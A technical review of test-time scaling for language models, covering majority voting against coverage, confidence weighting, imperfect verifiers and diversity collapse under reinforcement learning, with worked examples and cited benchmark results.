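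| Samples | Vote, right answer at 0.60 | Vote, right answer at 0.40 | Coverage, right answer at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.9995 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

When the right answer has a probability of 0.40, more samples make the vote worse and coverage better on the same question.

When there are more than two possible answers, a vote can become more accurate and then less accurate as samples are added. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.30, a wrong one has 0.35, and many rare answers share the rest. The vote is right 30% of the time with one sample, about 40% with 16, 27% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. The first few samples make a rare answer unlikely to win, which helps both leading answers. As more are added, the vote increasingly goes to the more common of the two, which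 is wrong in this case.

As the number of samples grows, the vote's average accuracy on a test approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this share the "modal ceiling". A vote over fewer samples can exceed it by sometimes being right on questions whose modal answer is wrong.

One suggested rule is that the vote settles after roughly as many samples as the effective number of answers. This rule fails when two answers are nearly tied. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the effective number is 1.9, and the vote needs about 65 samples to return the more probable answer 95% of the time. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the effective number is 2.0, but the vote needs about 6,800 samples.

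### How widening can change the winner

Whether the modal answer is right depends on the gap between the right answer and its closest rival. Widening the sampling usually lowers the probability of both. In the following two examples, many rare answers share the remaining probability, and the figures for 16 samples are approximate:

| | Right answer | Main rival | Vote of 16 is right | Vote of very many samples |
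|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, narrow | 0.35 | 0.45 | 33% | wrong |
| Example 1, wide | 0.30 | 0.25 | 61% | right |
| Example 2, narrow | 0.40 | 0.35 | 59% | right |
| Example 2, wide | 0.25 | 0.30 | 39% | wrong |

Per-sample accuracy and coverage on the question both fall in each example. The vote improves in example 1 because the rival answer's probability falls by 0.20, while the right answer's falls by only 0.05. In example 2, the right answer's probability falls by 0.15 and the rival's by 0.05.

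The effective number of answers barely distinguishes the two cases. It rises from 3.1 to 6.6 in example 1 and from 3.5 to 6.6 in example 2. These figures leave out the rare answers, which would hardly change them.

Raising the temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability at a single step, but it can change how the final answers rank, because many different reasoning traces can lead to the same answer. Suppose a model has six possible traces and draws one by softmax. Three traces with a probability of 0.12 each lead to the right answer, one with 0.40 leads to a wrong answer, and two with 0.12 each lead to two other wrong answers. The right answer has a total probability of 0.36 and loses to the wrong answer with 0.40. Doubling the temperature replaces each trace's probability with its square root, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The right answer then has a total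 of 0.44, and the wrong answer that had 0.40 falls to 0.27.

A higher temperature tends to favour answers that many moderately likely reasoning traces reach over answers that depend on one very likely trace. This helps the vote if many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer and there is one likely mistake. It hurts if the right answer depends on one precise argument and many flawed arguments lead to the same wrong answer.

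### The gap between coverage and voting

Bay and Yearick measured how far voting falls short of coverage, using samples that other researchers had released:

| Test and model | Samples per question | Per-sample accuracy | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

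On MATH-500, at least one of the 1B model's samples was correct for nearly 90% of questions, but the vote gave the correct answer for fewer than half. The vote's accuracy stopped rising at about 64 samples.

The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH-500 questions, but the vote was right on 45%. So on most of the questions where the vote was right, the right answer had less than half the votes and won because the wrong votes were split among different answers. Wider sampling could help by splitting the wrong votes further, but it could also erase the right answer's lead when that lead is small.

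The models are small and date from 2024, so current models may have very different gaps. Each set of samples also used only one group of settings, so these results don't show whether other settings would raise the limit on voting.

Bay and Yearick proposed a test of that question but did not run it. The test would draw at least 256 samples for each of at least 200 problems, with various temperatures, top-p values and prompts. They predict that settings with a higher effective number of answers will have a higher limit on voting accuracy. The two examples above show that this doesn't follow from the mathematics, because the same increase in diversity can correct a vote or make it wrong.

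No one appears to have published the full test, but earlier experiments cover parts of it. Du and colleagues found that vote accuracy rises with temperature to a single peak and then falls, so the prediction is unlikely to hold at high temperatures. Lee and colleagues raised vote accuracy by spreading 16 samples over four plans instead of one. Helcig and Jaggi tested their count penalty on a second diffusion model, LLaDA-1.5. On GSM8K, the penalty raised coverage by 6.75 points and vote accuracy by only 2.46, about a third as much.

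### How often is the modal answer wrong?

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult part of the graduate-level science test. For each question, he compared the expected accuracy of a vote over all 64 samples with that of a single sample:

| Model | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | One sample | Vote of 64 |
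|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Voting reduced accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the possible losses are smaller than the possible gains. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability below 0.5, so voting lowers accuracy on that question by less than 50 points. If the most likely answer is right, its probability may be only slightly above 0.25 on a four-option question, so voting can raise accuracy by nearly 75 points. The largest losses were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

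Choosing the best number of samples for each question would raise accuracy over a single sample by an estimated 10 to 14 points, but this requires knowing which modal answers are right. Bahuguna tested whether agreement among samples could replace this knowledge. His rule drew eight samples, returned their majority answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise used a vote over 64. Its accuracy was almost the same as using 64 samples for every question, with only 63–71% as many samples. But even among the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the vote was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than for the questions where its samples agreed least.

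*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes GPQA questions on which every separate run produced a unanimous vote for the same wrong option. Some of this agreement may come from the option's position rather than its content. GPT-4.1-mini's vote accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled, although the test had only 48 questions and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Long reasoning affects voting in two opposite ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight samples per question. He measured how often wrong answers to the same question match:

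collision index = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. In the ten-sample example from the first section, the wrong answers are 64 four times, 48 twice and 72 once. The index is (12 + 2 + 0)/42 = 0.33, which is the chance that two different wrong samples match.

Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five tests). For the 8B model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The index also rose when only questions on which both modes made at least two errors were counted, in all nine comparisons with enough such questions, so the reasoning mode making errors on different questions does not fully explain the increase.

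Matching errors are harder to outvote, but the models also made fewer of them. On average, the share of questions with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, a vote of eight achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over one sample, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. If a model makes few errors but repeats them, more samples of the same kind will add little to a vote. Settings that make those errors more varied could help, but Althoubi used only a temperature of 0.6, so he did not test this.

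Varied samples can still share an error. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) had a model look for faulty cells in 100 data tables. On 62 of them, a majority vote scored worse than the average single sample. Voting did no better on tables where the samples flagged very different cells than on tables where they mostly agreed. The samples at temperature 0.7 tended to miss the same faulty cells the model missed at temperature 0.

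### Many candidates, poor choices

In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which wider sampling greatly raised coverage but lowered accuracy. They asked models to predict what position a user of the Hacker News forum would take in a new discussion, given the user's earlier comments. Each discussion had four to ten possible positions.

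One method was Verbalized Sampling (enumeration with a stated probability for each response). Another was Universal Self-Consistency, which chooses among ordinary samples by agreement. Both produced four candidates. The results for Gemini 3.7 Flash were:

| Method | Coverage | Right choice when covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Sampling | 73.2% | 34.8% | 25.5% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 33.8% | 81% | 27.3% |
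| One direct prediction | – | – | 27.5% |

Accuracy is coverage multiplied by the share of covered cases in which the method chooses correctly. For Verbalized Sampling, 0.732 × 0.348 = 0.255.

The four candidates from Verbalized Sampling nearly always took different positions, so a majority vote could not have chosen among them. The method had to use the model's stated probabilities instead, and choosing by these was only a little better than picking one of the four at random. By contrast, four ordinary samples in a related consensus method contained only 1.29 different positions on average, so there was rarely much to choose between.

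Verbalized Sampling was also less accurate than a single prediction with Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.8% against 24.5%) and Qwen3-8B (20.6% against 26.9%). Unlike in mathematics, several positions may be plausible for the same person, and no calculation can settle which one the person took. It is therefore hard to tell from the candidates alone which is correct.

### Overriding the vote

If the most common answer is wrong, a system can improve on the vote only by returning a different answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) studies this question using 150 recent contest problems and three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With 16 samples per problem, the vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time.

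A perfect selection rule would therefore gain 9.3 points. The right answer was among the samples in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, so correcting the other 57% would require new answers. The gap between voting and coverage is much smaller here than for the 1B model on MATH-500, but the problems, models and number of samples all differ.

Ma and Zhang call a change from wrong to right a *rescue* and a change from right to wrong a *regression*. The change in accuracy is

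(rescues − regressions) / number of cases

They generated eight further responses and replaced the vote if at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer, testing k from 5 to 8. The responses came from one of three sources:

- **More reasoning by the same model.** This rarely changed the vote, and never did so when k was 7 or 8. The new responses have the same answer probabilities as the old ones, so they usually confirm the modal answer.
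- **Programs written by the same model.** These made 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases at k = 5, and 2.59 rescues with no regressions at k = 6. A program may avoid an arithmetic mistake, but it can still solve the wrong problem.
- **Reasoning by another model.** A more accurate helper made more rescues than regressions at every k, with 9.04 rescues per 100 cases at k = 5. A less accurate helper made more regressions than rescues at k = 5 and k = 6.

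When a more accurate model is available as a helper, it is usually simpler to use that model alone. When the weakest of the three models was paired with either of the others, the pair was less accurate than a vote over the helper's eight responses alone. No pair was clearly more accurate than its better member.

Requiring more agreement made overrides rarer but not consistently more reliable. With more accurate helpers, the share of overrides that were rescues fell from 84% at k = 7 to 54% at k = 8. But the unanimous overrides involved only five different problems, so this drop may be due to chance.

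### Weighting votes by confidence

Another approach gives more weight to traces that the model wrote with greater confidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, calculate the confidence at each token as

C = −(1/k) Σ ln p_j

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens, with k usually set to 20. The value is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very small probabilities and large negative logarithms. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while three equal probabilities give 1.10.

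The program then combines the token values into one score for each trace. The simplest score averages the whole trace. *Tail confidence* averages only the last 2,048 tokens, where a trace reaches its conclusion. Another score averages the least confident stretches, on the reasoning that a brief breakdown can ruin an otherwise confident trace.

A *confidence-weighted vote* adds up the confidence scores of the traces that reach each answer, instead of counting each trace as one vote. In the ten-sample example, the wrong answer 64 has four votes and the right answer 56 has three. If the traces ending in 64 score 2.0 each and those ending in 56 score 3.0 each, 56 wins by 9 to 8. For 56 to beat 64, its traces must have an average score more than a third higher, so smaller differences in confidence don't change which of the two wins.

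A stronger version, *confidence filtering*, discards the less confident traces before the vote. With enough samples, the vote then picks the most common answer among the remaining traces. Filtering can therefore correct a wrong vote if the wrong answers come mostly from low-confidence traces, but it can reduce accuracy if the model is most confident when it is wrong.

Fu and colleagues drew 512 traces per question. Each cell gives accuracy in percent for a plain vote, a vote weighted by average confidence, and a weighted vote over the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence:

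| Test | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 / 86.7 / 93.3 | 85.3 / 85.7 / 89.4 | 96.7 / 96.7 / 97.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 82.3 / 82.3 / 87.4 | 80.1 / 80.0 / 80.2 | 97.0 / 97.1 / 99.9 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 93.2 / 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.3 / 93.3 / 91.2 | 86.7 / 86.8 / 89.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.6 / 69.9 / 83.9 | 63.3 / 63.3 / 62.9 | 92.9 / 92.9 / 88.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.5 / 72.5 / 74.0 | 72.2 / 72.3 / 72.5 | – |

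(BRUMO and HMMT are university-run mathematics contests.)

Weighting alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Filtering did better than the plain vote in 11 of the 14 cases, by up to 14.3 points, and worse in the other three, by up to 4.0. Keeping 90% of the traces was safer but usually changed little.

Fu and colleagues averaged each result over 64 repetitions, all using the same pool of 4,096 traces per question. Averaging removes most of the chance variation from drawing traces, but not from which questions are on the test. On a 30-question contest, the 14.3-point gain amounts to about four questions.

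Filtering can also save computation. One version completes 16 traces to set a confidence threshold, then stops any later trace whose confidence over recent tokens falls below it. Sampling ends once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2024, the strict setting used 78% fewer tokens with DeepSeek-8B and raised accuracy from 86.7% to 92.5%. On HMMT 2025, it used 76% fewer tokens with GPT-OSS-120B but lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.0%.

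### Later tests of confidence

Later studies found smaller benefits. Althoubi compared seven methods of weighting votes with a plain vote on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than the plain vote after correcting for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' results for weighting alone. Althoubi did not test filtering, and eight samples would leave little to filter.

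Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, did test it, with 128 traces per question from a 1.5B reasoning model:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Top 10% by tail confidence | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| Top 90% by tail confidence | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| Weights from a trained network | 94.1 | 94.9 | 82.4 |

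Keeping only 10% of the traces lowered accuracy on all three tests, by seven points on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that this differs from the earlier results because 10% leaves about 13 traces here and about 51 in the study by Fu and colleagues. The models and tests also differ, so the number of traces may not fully explain the difference. The trained network did best, but its largest gain over a plain vote was equivalent to about two questions on a 300-question test.

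On web-browsing tasks, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% success for the best confidence-based method and 43.2% for a majority vote.

Confidence may reflect how easy a question is more than which of its samples are right. Bahuguna measured the ratio between the probability Qwen2.5-7B gave the option it chose and the probability it gave the next most likely one. Across all questions, right samples were about six percentage points more likely than wrong ones to have a very high ratio. But a vote compares only samples for the same question, and among those there was no clear difference. Samples that disagreed with the majority typically had ratios just as high, in the hundreds of millions.

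A confidence signal can also change meaning between settings. In Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3-8B, answers with higher token probabilities were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but less likely to be right when it was on. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) had a 1.7B model judge its own high-temperature answers to exam questions. The quarter of answers that the model rated most likely to be true were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. Filtering by confidence therefore doesn't reliably remove the extra errors that a high temperature produces.

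Other methods look at how confidence changes along a trace. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, found that confidence rises more between the start and end of correct traces than of incorrect ones. They add this rise to the average confidence and score each answer as

(number of traces)^α × average trace score

where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α below 1 reduces the influence of the vote count. At α = 0.5, for example, four votes count only 1.15 times as much as three, so a moderate difference in confidence can change the result. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods on four mathematics contests with four model families. The method needs a few questions with known answers to set the weight given to the rise in confidence.

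Confidence filtering also needs some disagreement among the samples. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) compares using a fixed amount of reinforcement learning to train one set of added weights with using it to train several separate sets, whose samples are pooled for a vote. With 160 votes per question, confidence filtering raised accuracy by about half a point for the mixed pool and for the untrained model. It did not raise accuracy for the model trained with a single set, whose errors were the most strongly correlated.

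## When can a checker turn coverage into accuracy?

A majority vote usually discards a right answer that only one or two samples reach. A verifier can still select it, because it rates each solution separately instead of counting how many samples agree. But most verifiers also accept some wrong answers, and wider sampling tends to produce more of those.

### A perfect verifier

A perfect verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, so accuracy with it equals coverage. A setting that raises coverage by ten points therefore also raises accuracy by ten points, no matter how much per-sample accuracy falls.

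Proof checkers come close to this ideal. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so any proof it accepts is correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that a proof checker that sometimes runs out of time on a correct proof does little harm, because the system can draw more samples until one passes. But a correct proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't solve the original problem, and *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls translating problems into formal language a significant challenge.

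Some puzzles also have exact checks. For Countdown, a program only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that the solution uses the given numbers. Thorough tests for code are nearly exact, but a finite set of tests can miss a bug.

### When wrong answers get through

Suppose a sample is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. A share pt of all samples is then right and accepted, and a share (1−p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is

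pt / [pt + (1−p)f]

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use this formula for a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, 100 samples give on average:

| p | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 8 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.32 |

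The same verifier is therefore fairly reliable on an easy question and wrong two times out of three on a hard one. Drawing more samples doesn't change this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of returning a right answer when the system draws N samples and picks at random among the accepted ones:

(pt / s) × [1 − (1−s)^N], where s = pt + (1−p)f

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. At p = 0.05, going from ten samples to 100 raises accuracy from 0.25 to 0.32, while coverage rises from 0.40 to 0.99.

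Wider sampling can therefore raise coverage and lower accuracy at the same time. Suppose a test has four questions and the system draws 20 samples for each:

| | Narrow sampling | Wide sampling |
|---|---|---|
| p on three of the questions | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| p on the fourth | 0 | 0.05 |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy with f = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy with f = 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

With f = 0.1, wide sampling gains about 0.31 on the fourth question but loses about 0.17 on each of the other three. With f = 0.01, the losses nearly disappear and wide sampling is more accurate overall. The example assumes that t and f stay the same when sampling widens, but they may change, since a high temperature also produces garbled samples that are easy to reject. Both rates are therefore worth measuring again at the new settings.

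The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the odds for a single sample, p/(1−p), multiplied by t/f. At p = 0.05 the odds are 1 to 19, and a verifier with t/f = 9 raises them to 9 to 19. For 90% of accepted answers to be right at that p, the ratio would have to be 171, which means an f of about 0.005. Rejecting right answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. Halving both t and f leaves the ratio unchanged and only doubles the number of samples needed.

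An imperfect verifier also does less damage when there are few samples. Iyengar proves that wrong acceptances lower the chance of success by at most N × f, where N is the number of samples and f is the verifier's false-acceptance rate. With f = 0.001, that limit is one percentage point for ten samples, but 100 percentage points for a thousand, which rules nothing out.

### Tests that miss bugs

Stroebl and colleagues released *Inference Scaling fLaws*, as their paper was first titled, after results such as those of Brown and colleagues had raised hopes that weak models could match strong ones by sampling more. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether a program was correct. One task, for example, asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that turned every number into an integer passed the original tests,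 which contained only integers, but failed the hidden tests, which included decimals.

Among the programs that passed the tests, weaker models had a larger share of wrong ones. As the number of samples grows, a model's accuracy approaches the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a stronger model's single-sample accuracy is already above that share, the weaker model can't match the stronger one however many samples it draws. Several models were in this position relative to GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would shrink it.

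The researchers also asked how many samples are worth drawing when a wrong program does harm. They gave one point for returning a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave zero if nothing passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the score subtracted nothing for drawing more. The tasks still unsolved after a few samples are the harder ones, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. With small penalties, the best number was much higher for some models. The researchers didn't establish which penalty fits real software work.

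Iyengar later confirmed that these errors depend on the model, but measured f, the share of *wrong* programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. Stroebl's rate is higher for weak models, while f is higher for strong ones, presumably because their mistakes are subtler. Across 17 models on HumanEval, f ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose every correct program passes, and a weak model with an f of 1.5% is right 10% of the time, while a strong model with an f of 31% is right 85% of the time. Then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

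### More samples, a second model or a second check?

A fixed budget can go towards more samples, samples from another model, or repeated checks of the same samples. Iyengar compared these options using samples and verdicts that other researchers had released.

Drawing more samples raises accuracy until the verifier accepts at least one answer on nearly every question. After that, accuracy rises only if a larger share of the samples is correct (p) or if the verifier's true-positive rate (t) increases relative to its false-positive rate (f).

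With a perfect verifier, adding a second model helps if it does better than the first on the questions the first still fails. But models tend to fail on the same questions. The success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on competition mathematics had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing them added 1.6 points, compared with the five it would have added if their failures were independent.

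Repeating a check helps only if it raises t/f, the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. In Iyengar's study, each check asked one of eight language models, chosen at random, to judge the answer, and the majority of the checks decided whether to accept it. On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. t/f fell from 1.84 to 1.79, and accuracy barely changed. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer, so a majority tends to confirm those mistakes. On GPQA, nine checks lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four samples and by 4.8 points with 64.

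A verifier can lower accuracy when there is only one sample. On real software faults, an agent fixed 32.5% of the issues with one attempt. Discarding every patch that a language model rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one worked better with four or more.

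Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small set of questions with known answers to estimate the success rates and the verifier's errors, then predicts the result of each way to use the budget. Its choices came within 0.8 points of the best option in hindsight on every kind of test, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one kind. For example, always using the strongest model lost 12 points on competition mathematics because the smallest budgets were too small for even one sample from it. The verifier in that comparison was simulated. The formula also treats samples of the same question as independent, so it doesn't cover methods that steer samples away from one another.

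### Choosing the highest score

Learned verifiers usually give a score instead of a verdict, so the accuracy of best-of-N at large N depends on which solutions get the highest scores.

Suppose a verifier scores right solutions 0.8 and most wrong ones 0.3, but one sample in 100 contains a persuasive mistake and scores 0.95. If each sample has a 20% chance of being right, best-of-N is right 20% of the time with one sample, 81% with ten, 37% with 100 and less than 1% with 500, even though coverage keeps rising. The verifier ranks nearly every pair of right and wrong solutions correctly, but a large enough pool almost always contains a persuasive mistake that outscores every right solution.

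Dorner and colleagues prove that results with few samples generally can't predict results with many. On one grade-school problem, two verifiers gave nearly the same accuracy at first and then diverged. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that sampling until a score passes a threshold is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of samples. Both methods approach the same limit, but the threshold method is harder to run in parallel because the number of samples isn't known in advance.

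Experiments with learned scores have had mixed results. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that a strong verifier can find correct but rare answers that a vote misses, and finds that verifiers that output only a score are more practical on realistic budgets than those that write out an assessment. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had a model check its own randomly sampled answers and saw sustained improvement as they scaled this up. Iyengar's comparison included Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers. Picking the answer Weaver scored highest gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge's check.

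A common compromise is to weight each vote by the verifier's score instead of the model's confidence. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), this beat both a plain vote and best-of-N on the 2024 AIME with eight or more samples from 1.5B models. It protects against a single wrong answer with a high score, but like a plain vote, it puts rare correct answers at a disadvantage.

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, measured that disadvantage. They drew 16 samples for each of 441 hard geometry problems from a fine-tuned 7B model and trained another 7B model to score them. Per-sample accuracy was 24.2% and coverage 68.9%, but a plain vote returned the right answer for only 33.6% of the problems, best-of-16 for 36.5% and the score-weighted vote for 38.0%. Selection depended heavily on how many of the 16 samples were right:

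| Right samples out of 16 | Best-of-16 correct (%) | Score-weighted vote correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| Two | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Three or more | 67.7 | 75.6 |

When only one sample is right, picking at random would succeed 6% of the time, so the scores contain a little information. Taking more samples adds coverage mostly on questions with one or two right samples. Going from eight samples to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the score-weighted vote stayed at about 38%.

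In a smaller test on 81 of the problems, Yue and Qu replaced four of 16 samples from one model with samples from another. Coverage rose from 80.3% to 81.0%, but the accuracy of the best selection method fell from 59.3% to 57.9%. Each change is about one problem, so this is only weak evidence of the same trade-off.

### When many answers are valid

Variety among correct answers never hurts coverage, but it can split a vote. Suppose 60% of a model's samples are correct, spread evenly over four different answers, and the other 40% share one wrong answer. Each correct answer gets 15% of the votes, so the wrong answer wins. A perfect verifier would still pick a correct answer, because it needs only one correct sample.

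*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from causal reasoning. A typical question shows a graph of which variables affect which others, and asks for a set of variables to hold fixed so that common causes don't distort a comparison. Several sets may work. The paper's verifier, CALVER, requires each solution to have six labelled parts, including the graph, the proposed set and the answer. It checks each part with standard graph algorithms, without an answer key, and returns the solution that passes the most checks. If several tie, it returns the earliest.

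With a fine-tuned 7B model, CALVER's accuracy rose from 20.6% with one sample to 44.7% with eight and 57.9% with 32. Majority voting reached 32.5% and did not improve between 16 and 32 samples. On a broader collection of eight-sample sets, CALVER scored 42.1%, while majority voting, a learned reward model, a language-model judge and the model's own confidence scored between 27% and 31%. A version of CALVER that checked only the format scored 23.5%, so the gain came from testing whether the proposed set is valid.

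These questions favour CALVER because it has the correct graph and its validity check applies the same rule as the final grading. It still makes mistakes, partly because a valid answer in a badly formatted solution loses points. In the 576 sets of samples that contained a valid answer, it corrected 197 wrong votes and overturned 54 right ones.

In a harder test, the model had to reconstruct the graph from a prose description in each sample. CALVER checked the answer against that reconstruction, and the researchers graded it against the true graph. CALVER beat the vote by 14 to 24 points, although only about a third of the reconstructions were exact when the descriptions were indirect. An error in one part of the graph often doesn't affect the answer. The approach also worked on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, where a truth table replaced the graph algorithms and accuracy was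 16 to 37 points higher than with a vote.

A formal check this good may make repeated sampling unnecessary. When the text stated the graph clearly, extracting one graph and solving the problem exactly gave the right answer 93–97% of the time, compared with 82–84% for CALVER. The two methods were about equal on narrative descriptions. Sampling and checking is therefore most useful when the model can't reliably translate the problem in a single attempt.

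### Right answers with unsound reasoning

A sample can reach the right answer by faulty steps and still count towards coverage. Yue and Qu tested for this on 195 geometry problems where at least one sample had the right answer. For each problem, they took a high-scoring solution with the right answer and a high-scoring solution with a wrong one. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether the given facts supported the reasoning, without telling it which answer was right. It judged 12 of the 195 right-answer solutions sound, found an error in 181 and was uncertain about two. It judged none of the wrong-answer solutions sound.

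Common errors included using theorems whose conditions did not hold and inventing relations between parts of the figure. People agreed with all 20 verdicts they reviewed, and a second model agreed with 33 of 34, but these were small, targeted checks. About 12% of the rejections involved facts about the figure that the text given to the model did not fully specify, so GPT-5.4 may have been too strict. The researchers also chose which solutions to audit, so 12 in 195 isn't the rate for all right answers or for those a system would return.

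Wang, Yang and colleagues had people check solutions to contest problems step by step. Accuracy rose with the number of samples whether they counted every right answer or only those with sound reasoning, but the gap between the two counts persisted. Unsound solutions made up a larger share of the right answers on harder tests. They were also more common in coverage than among the solutions best-of-N returned, so counting only sound solutions narrowed the difference between coverage and best-of-N. Part of the accuracy that selection appears to lose therefore comes from right answers with unsound reasoning, which a good verifier should reject. The study did not include models that write long reasoning traces, so the problem may be larger or smaller in current models.

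Faulty steps that happen to lead to the right number matter to a user who needs a proof or an explanation, but not to one who needs only the number. A verifier trained on final answers may not help the first user. Yue and Qu's scoring model, for instance, learned to predict whether a solution's answer matched the key, not whether its steps were valid.

### How deployed systems choose

Developers have published little about how their products choose among parallel samples. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as its thinking model run with parallel computation. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) described GPT-5.5 Pro in nearly the same words. Neither description includes a selection rule.

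When Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking in 2025, it described choosing among sampled answers by majority vote, with a second language model that checks the work, or with a learned scoring function. The passage, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, describes experiments, not a product. According to Dorner and colleagues, the later Claude 4 used best-of-N in its "high compute" mode.

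The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a research system for repairing software that produces ten candidate edits for each issue, each with its own test. The system runs the model-written tests, keeps the three edits that pass the most of them, and uses a separate model run to choose among those three. Stroebl and colleagues note that model-written tests carry an extra risk, because they can reject correct programs as well as pass faulty ones.

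## How does training change the diversity left to sample?

Training changes which solutions a model produces, and a selection rule can only choose among those. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune it on worked examples, and many then train it on preferences between outputs or with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These stages can raise per-sample accuracy while making the samples more alike. This diversity collapse can leave the trained model with lower coverage than the base model when each is sampled many times.

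### Why probability gathers on a few solutions

In RLVR, a model learns from its own samples. Suppose it solves a question by method A with probability 0.10 and by method B with probability 0.02, and otherwise gets it wrong.

1. The model draws eight samples. On average, 0.8 of them succeed with method A and 0.16 with method B.
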